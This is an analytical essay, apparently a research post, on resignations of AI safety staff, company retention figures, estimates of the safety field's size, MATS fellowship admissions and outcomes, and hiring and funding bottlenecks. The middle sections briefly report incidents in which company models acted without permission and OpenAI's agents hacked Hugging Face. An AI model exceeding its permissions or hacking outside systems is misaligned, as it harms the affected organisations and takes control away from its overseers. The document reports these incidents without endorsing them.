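David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. In the essay, he criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which become larger as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). TechCrunch covered the resignation but did not report any link to the three dismissals.

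华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed but sensational summary of the essay from a Chinese financial news site, gives more of his reasoning. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. In one incident, staff took two and a half hours to stop a training run after a monitoring system raised an alarm. He wanted AI companies to copy safety methods from such industries, and thought the pressure to do so would have to come from outside.

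Most of Robinson's complaint would apply even if AGI were 20 years away, because a company can be careless however far off AGI is. A shorter timeline makes the carelessness more dangerous and leaves less time to correct it. A study that recorded only when he expected AGI would therefore miss much of his reason for leaving.

### Bengio's call to leave

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to quit. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to researchers he trained and those who built on his work. He grants that staff have far more information and resources than the public, and says he is not judging those who stay. But he argues that companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because they can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.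 He does not expect governments to regulate in time.

Bengio also describes his own motivated reasoning, saying he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he didn't want to believe his life's work could do harm. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. He spent most of his career in universities, so his example suggests people can resist such warnings even without company shares or pressure from an employer.

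The obvious risk is that the wrong people will follow Bengio's advice. Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable when Coxon left, but a company that loses a safety researcher may build its next model just as quickly and test it less thoroughly. The advice makes most sense for safety staff whose work mainly helps the company sell its models, or who could achieve more elsewhere, and less sense for someone who can stop a dangerous release.

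Bengio, like company managers, has an interest in recruiting. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and told readers it needed "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so some researchers who leave may have a well-funded alternative. LawZero is only a year old, so researchers who expect AGI in 2027 have more reason to doubt that it can produce anything useful in time than those who expect AGI in 2032 and can give it several years.

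### Researchers who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger also said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc interprets this to mean that Hubinger finds the usual argument for staying good enough, which is that a less worried competitor would otherwise take the lead.

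Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Speaking for himself, he said developers kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers still had no reliable way to align it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both researchers.

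Their posts count against the prediction that people who join AI companies come to think the danger is small, at least on Anthropic's safety teams. But value drift could take another form. In a passage that Bengio quotes from *Time*, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. Such a person still believes in the danger but no longer thinks it can be stopped. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had reached this view by weighing the evidence or by working among people who already held it.

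On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and a committee with final approval over safety decisions. 华尔街见闻 reports that when he joined, Christiano warned of a real risk that rapid AI progress would cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Robinson quoted this warning in the essay explaining why he had left. The same forecast was therefore part of Christiano's case for joining and Robinson's for leaving, though a seat on a safety committee gives far more direct power than most staff have.

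Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree more about whether companies and governments could agree to slow down than about how dangerous AI is. Suppose such an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. A resignation that made the agreement 0.1 percentage points more likely would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. On these numbers, a safety researcher should leave only if working at the company for another year or two would reduce the risk by less than that. Someone who thinks an agreement is impossible should give no weight to this effect of resigning, however soon they expect AGI.

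The political effect of a resignation also varies widely. Mills reported that Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. Few people who leave can expect that much attention. Later resignations may get less notice because the story is no longer new, or more if they convince the public that the concern is widespread.

Staff can also press for a slowdown without leaving. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that, partly in response to the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. The incidents alone were a strong reason to pause, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Still, far more worried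 employees signed the letter than resigned publicly.

### What retention figures can show

The *State of Talent Report* (2025), by the venture capital firm SignalFire, uses a database of professional profiles to estimate the share of employees who stayed at each AI company for at least two years. It counts only people hired at least two years earlier. The last column below converts the share into an average annual departure rate.

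| Company | Still there after two years | Average leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way. Worried researchers may prefer a company with a reputation for caution, though a more ordinary explanation also fits, which is that people like to join a fast-growing company whose shares may rise.

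If such ratios compare the numbers of people who move rather than the rates, differences in company size can produce much of the gap. Suppose one company has 2,000 engineers, its rival has 500, and each loses 2% of its engineers to the other in a year. Forty people move one way and ten the other, a ratio of four to one, even though engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch.

The retention figures cover people hired by early 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller, and they predate the departures of 2026. Online profiles can also be out of date, and they rarely show whether someone resigned or lost their job. Coxon and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed would all appear in such data as people who had left.

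### Why public resignations mislead

Journalists report a resignation when someone gives a striking reason for it, so people appear to leave for reasons of conscience much more often than they do. If a company has 5,000 employees and 15% leave each year, 750 people leave. If six of them publish warnings about AI, they make up 0.8% of departures but may receive nearly all the coverage.

Public warnings can also undercount the people who left for reasons of conscience. Some may stay quiet to protect friendships, future jobs or the value of their shares. If another 30 people at the imaginary company left for the same reason without saying so, the true share would be 4.8%, six times the share who spoke publicly but still a small minority.

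Money affects who can resign and when. 凤凰网 reported that, after Robinson's essay, some online commenters wanted anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. If many staff resign after their shares vest, they might be acting on worries they had held for years but could not afford to act on earlier. An analyst who compared only the dates of resignations and forecasts could mistake these resignations for a response to shorter timelines.

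The timing of public statements can mislead too. Benton had already left Anthropic when Coxon resigned and had planned to explain the decision eventually, but wrote sooner because of Coxon's announcement. Two essays in one week looked like a sudden wave of departures, although the two had left about two weeks apart and Coxon's resignation did not cause Benton's departure.

Moves within a company are even harder to see. Suppose that in one year 40 people move from safety teams to capabilities teams and 25 move the other way. The safety teams have lost a net 15 people, more than resigned publicly in the earlier example, but no one has changed employer. Job titles are an imperfect guide to these moves because safety and capabilities work overlap, and paper authorship reveals less as companies publish less. Companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how many staff move between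 these teams each year, with separate figures for those who resign or lose their jobs.

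## How hiring limits decide who gets in

Surveys and resignations can show that researchers want to work on AI safety, but most can do so only if someone funds them and, early in their careers, supervises them. If funding or supervision is scarce, a belief in shorter AI timelines may produce thousands more applicants but only a few more safety researchers.

### Counting the people who work on safety

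Stephen McAleese made one of the few public estimates of the field's size. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents did technical work and 100 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025, his estimates had risen to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

For the 2025 figures, McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. He then estimated how many people at each one worked on safety, using team pages, LinkedIn and published research. The count missed people whose employer doesn't describe itself as a safety organisation, such as an academic who spends half the week on alignment and half on ordinary language-model research. It also missed some Chinese institutes. The estimates for listed organisations can be wrong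 too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical safety staff there, compared with 10 on the list.

Other errors make the total too high. One organisation appeared twice, first with 10 staff and then with 40. A Cambridge institute was listed with 25 non-technical staff, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned risks from very advanced AI. For technical work, the omissions are probably larger than the double counting.

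The rise from 300 to 600 technical staff is growth of 26% a year, but the two totals cover different groups of people. The 2022 figure included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, many of whom would not appear in a list of organisations. Without them, the number would have risen from about 220 to 620, or 41% a year. Some of those academics' research groups are on the 2025 list, so the true rate is probably between 26% and 41%. McAleese's model gives 21%, which is probably too low because the model assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded.

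Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. If growth continued at 26–41%, the field would have had around 760 to 850 technical staff by this autumn.

Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. McAleese's lists have only 105 people at the first three companies, including governance staff. xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff, so it can't explain the gap. Olson may have counted people who deal with users' misuse of current products, but Mentat notes that her definition of a safety role is unknown.

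By Olson's figures, safety staff make up 3.4% of employees. The other 10,600 or so include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so this percentage doesn't give the ratio of safety to capabilities staff. If half of those other employees were researchers and engineers making models more capable, there would be 14 such people for every one working on safety, or seven if only a quarter were.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

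Many newcomers try to enter the field through MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors each round. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the applicant figures for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 40% |
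| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or mentoring team | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants overall. The largest cut came before mentors read any applications. A language model scored people's research experience, technical skills and soft skills, and MATS kept roughly the top 600 in its main track to give mentors a manageable number to review. Mentors also ranked 63 people who went onto a waiting list instead of receiving an offer. These people had impressed at least one mentor, so many of them probably missed out because there weren't enough places.

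Selection also involves a good deal of luck. MATS (2026) compared applications from earlier rounds with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. The information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the round. A coding test helped decide who got in, but its scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. These comparisons understate how informative applications are, because MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected, who include the weakest applicants. Still, they suggest that many rejected applicants would have done about as well as some of those who got in.

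Applications to research training programmes have risen quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, including a few duplicates, up from 1,296 in the previous round. SPAR, a larger programme, received 6,000 in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs it. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones also grew. Many applicants said their interest began with recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those events may have made AI seem more dangerous without shortening anyone's timeline.

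Acceptance rates have not always fallen as applications increased. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and between 4% and 7% in summer 2025, depending on whether unfinished applications are counted. The 2026 rate is within the 2025 range. Pivotal, which runs a similar fellowship, typically accepts about 3%.

A recent fall in the share of MATS applicants educated to doctoral level is not reliable evidence that short timelines are leading people to skip doctorates and enter the field sooner. The share rose from 20% to 28% over four rounds, then fell to 8% in summer 2026. But the education categories for that round add up to only 75% of applicants, compared with 98–101% in earlier rounds, so the fall may reflect a change in how MATS recorded education.

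### What happened to the fellows

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control (limiting the harm that a misaligned system could do), but only 49% had a job or internship doing so. The other 29% were doing alignment research independently.

One respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. Two more alumni gave the same answer too late to be included in the statistics, and MATS listed all three for transparency. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another described their job there as "alignment and pretraining". The third was in an incubator working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which hardly fits the usual meaning of capabilities work. Even if all three count, they make up 4% of the 74 people who answered.

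The 78% figure leaves out the 85 or so alumni who didn't reply. Depending on how many of them worked on alignment, the share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. People who have left a field usually have less reason to answer a survey from the programme that trained them, so the true share is probably below 78%, and the share in capabilities work may be higher than 4%.

Results were worse for a group of fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation. A third were independent researchers, and 17% had not found work by December. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who did. The percentages fit a group of about 18 people, so the 6% was probably one person.

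A survey from the third quarter of 2025 seems to contradict this, but it can't show how many fellows leading AI companies hired. MATS (2026) received 123 replies and analysed 106. When its figures for each round are combined, about 95% of these respondents worked at an "AI safety org" and 81% at a "frontier lab", which normally means a leading AI company, so at least 76% must fall into both categories. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic could reasonably count as both, but it is hard to believe that four-fifths of the respondents worked at leading companies. The overlap more likely comes from how MATS sorted the answers.

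MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound. Nearly a third of the respondents had joined in summer 2025, so they had little time to look for a job. MATS's advertisement for the summer 2026 round said that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but did not include these warnings.

### The shortage of supervisors

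In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. An organisation with money for ten juniors may hire only two, because the quality of supervision falls if each senior person takes on too many. It therefore looks for people who can work independently from the start. A few large organisations had room to supervise more people but couldn't get approval for extra posts. This account rests on one interviewer's impressions of the conversations and gives no figures for unfilled posts.

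This limit is slow to lift. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, each of whom can guide two juniors for three years. About 67 of its 200 junior places open each year, however many people apply. If half the juniors become supervisors when they finish, the field gains about 33 supervisors a year, but people hired today won't be ready to supervise until late 2029. Many current forecasts put AGI around that date or earlier. Recruiting 30 experienced supervisors from elsewhere would create 60 places immediately.

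Because a bad hire wastes scarce supervision, organisations want strong evidence about each candidate. According to MATS, they give most weight to having worked with the person or to a recommendation from a trusted researcher, and less to publications and interviews. This helps people who have already got into a fellowship. In the 2025 alumni survey, 21 respondents credited MATS with giving them a mentor's reference, and 24 with professional connections. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, so it can watch people work for months before offering them a job. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* reports that more than 40% of the first cohort went on to join the company full-time.

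Fellowships may now be training more people than the field can employ. One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a research fellowship in AI safety in 2026, over three times McAleese's estimate of the field's entire technical workforce in 2025. Some will complete two programmes, and others will go back to a degree or an existing job. But if the field adds only 150 to 250 technical posts a year, most fellows who want one will have to wait or look elsewhere.

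Many experienced applicants say organisations cause some of the shortage themselves and could hire more broadly. In interviews this year, professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described trying to move into AI safety from fields such as government, law and technology. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants a round who immediately looked qualified, yet organisations leave some posts empty for months. Several employers also said they screened for signs of belonging to the AI safety community, such as attending its events. Someone who has managed engineers for 20 years might be able to supervise junior researchers without having those signs.

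Employers have reasons to be cautious. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. The professionals who agreed to be interviewed may have been unusually frustrated, since many were still looking for work.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, drew similar complaints in 2026 when it appealed for applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. One reader objected that such appeals lead thousands of able people to apply, and then the organisation rejects them all. He added that another fund gets by with temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two. The funder's representative replied that it often hires people straight from university, but can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Another reader pointed out that the recent graduates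 named in the reply had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

If employers believe AGI will arrive soon, they should be less choosy. Suppose an organisation can hire someone now who would do 80% as much useful work as its ideal candidate, or find the ideal candidate after eight more months of searching. If AGI arrives in two years, hiring now yields as much work as the ideal candidate would do in 1.6 years, and waiting yields 1.33 years' worth. If AGI arrives in ten years, hiring now yields 8 years' worth and waiting yields 9.33. The two choices yield the same amount of work if AGI arrives in three years and four months. This calculation leaves out the supervision a weaker hire might need, which is the drawback employers fear most, but it also leaves out the chance that the longer search will find nobody.

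### When employers and funders expect AGI soon

Funders' timelines affect how many jobs exist. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as one reason for spending more. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In 2025 it set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years.

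The number of jobs will not rise nearly as fast as the spending, because some of the money pays for computing power and higher salaries. Timelines also only partly explain the increase in spending. Coefficient Giving expects other donors to arrive soon and wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money well. Its grantmaking head thinks most of the work would be worthwhile even if AGI were a long way off. Staff time is now the main limit on the funder's growth, so the shortage of experienced people affects the supply of grants as well as jobs.

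Shorter timelines have also changed who gets the money. The funder's staff used to rely more on proposals people sent in. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they now spend more time deciding which projects are missing and recruiting founders to start them. This takes far more staff time per dollar, so they closed an open call for proposals. The change favours people with the experience and contacts to found an organisation over newcomers with good ideas but no reputation.

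Funders could also decide that training beginners is pointless because AGI will arrive before they can contribute. When Kairos started in 2024, it considered moving much of its effort elsewhere because it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, so it is expanding its support for university groups, with $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years. Kairos thinks the delay has shortened mainly because people feel a stronger sense of urgency. More people are leaving university for direct work or giving up well-paid jobs to retrain.

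This is some of the most direct evidence that urgency is changing careers, but it comes from an organisation announcing a grant and advertising jobs. The new estimate covers only the participants Kairos considers most promising, about the top tenth in SPAR and the top 30% in its university programme. Someone who moves quickly into a safety job is more likely to look promising, which would make the typical delay seem shorter than it is. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, while SPAR received 6,000 applications in one round.

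Fellowships take months rather than the years a doctorate takes, but this doesn't by itself show that they are a response to short timelines. MATS (2026) has moved to three rounds a year and shortened the autumn round to ten weeks, from 12 in summer. It describes the extra round as a way to expand capacity and doesn't mention timelines. MATS also says about 75% of fellows continue for another six to 12 months, so most train for at least eight months in total. Fellowships don't always replace doctorates either, since 22% of the spring 2024 group were pursuing one afterwards.

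Employers disagree about how short a trial can be. In interviews with MATS, some wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people. Others found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

Expected automation is a stronger reason to hire fewer juniors. In the same interviews, organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to write code and run experiments. Experienced engineers already got more from AI agents than juniors did, because juniors often accepted badly designed code. Technical organisations still most wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research plan, but a majority expected people who can invent new research directions to become more valuable within two years. MATS has not formally checked the accuracy of the predictions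 in its previous report, from 2024.

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly taking over the technical work in alignment research, while people will still have to choose the questions and judge whether a precise version of a problem captures the original worry. He therefore wants funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments. But researchers have usually learned to choose good questions by first working on other people's. A field that stops training juniors loses little if AGI arrives in three years, but will have too few senior researchers if it takes 15.

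The leading companies have the most reason to expect this kind of automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as a plan built around AI that improves AI. Yet Anthropic has expanded its fellowship this year, adding cohorts in May and July and covering more safety topics. It may think AI makes good junior researchers more productive for now, or mainly want to find the few who will become senior quickly. Neither motive would help an average applicant much. Students who leave university early because they think AGI is close may end up competing for the junior technical work that employers expect to need least.
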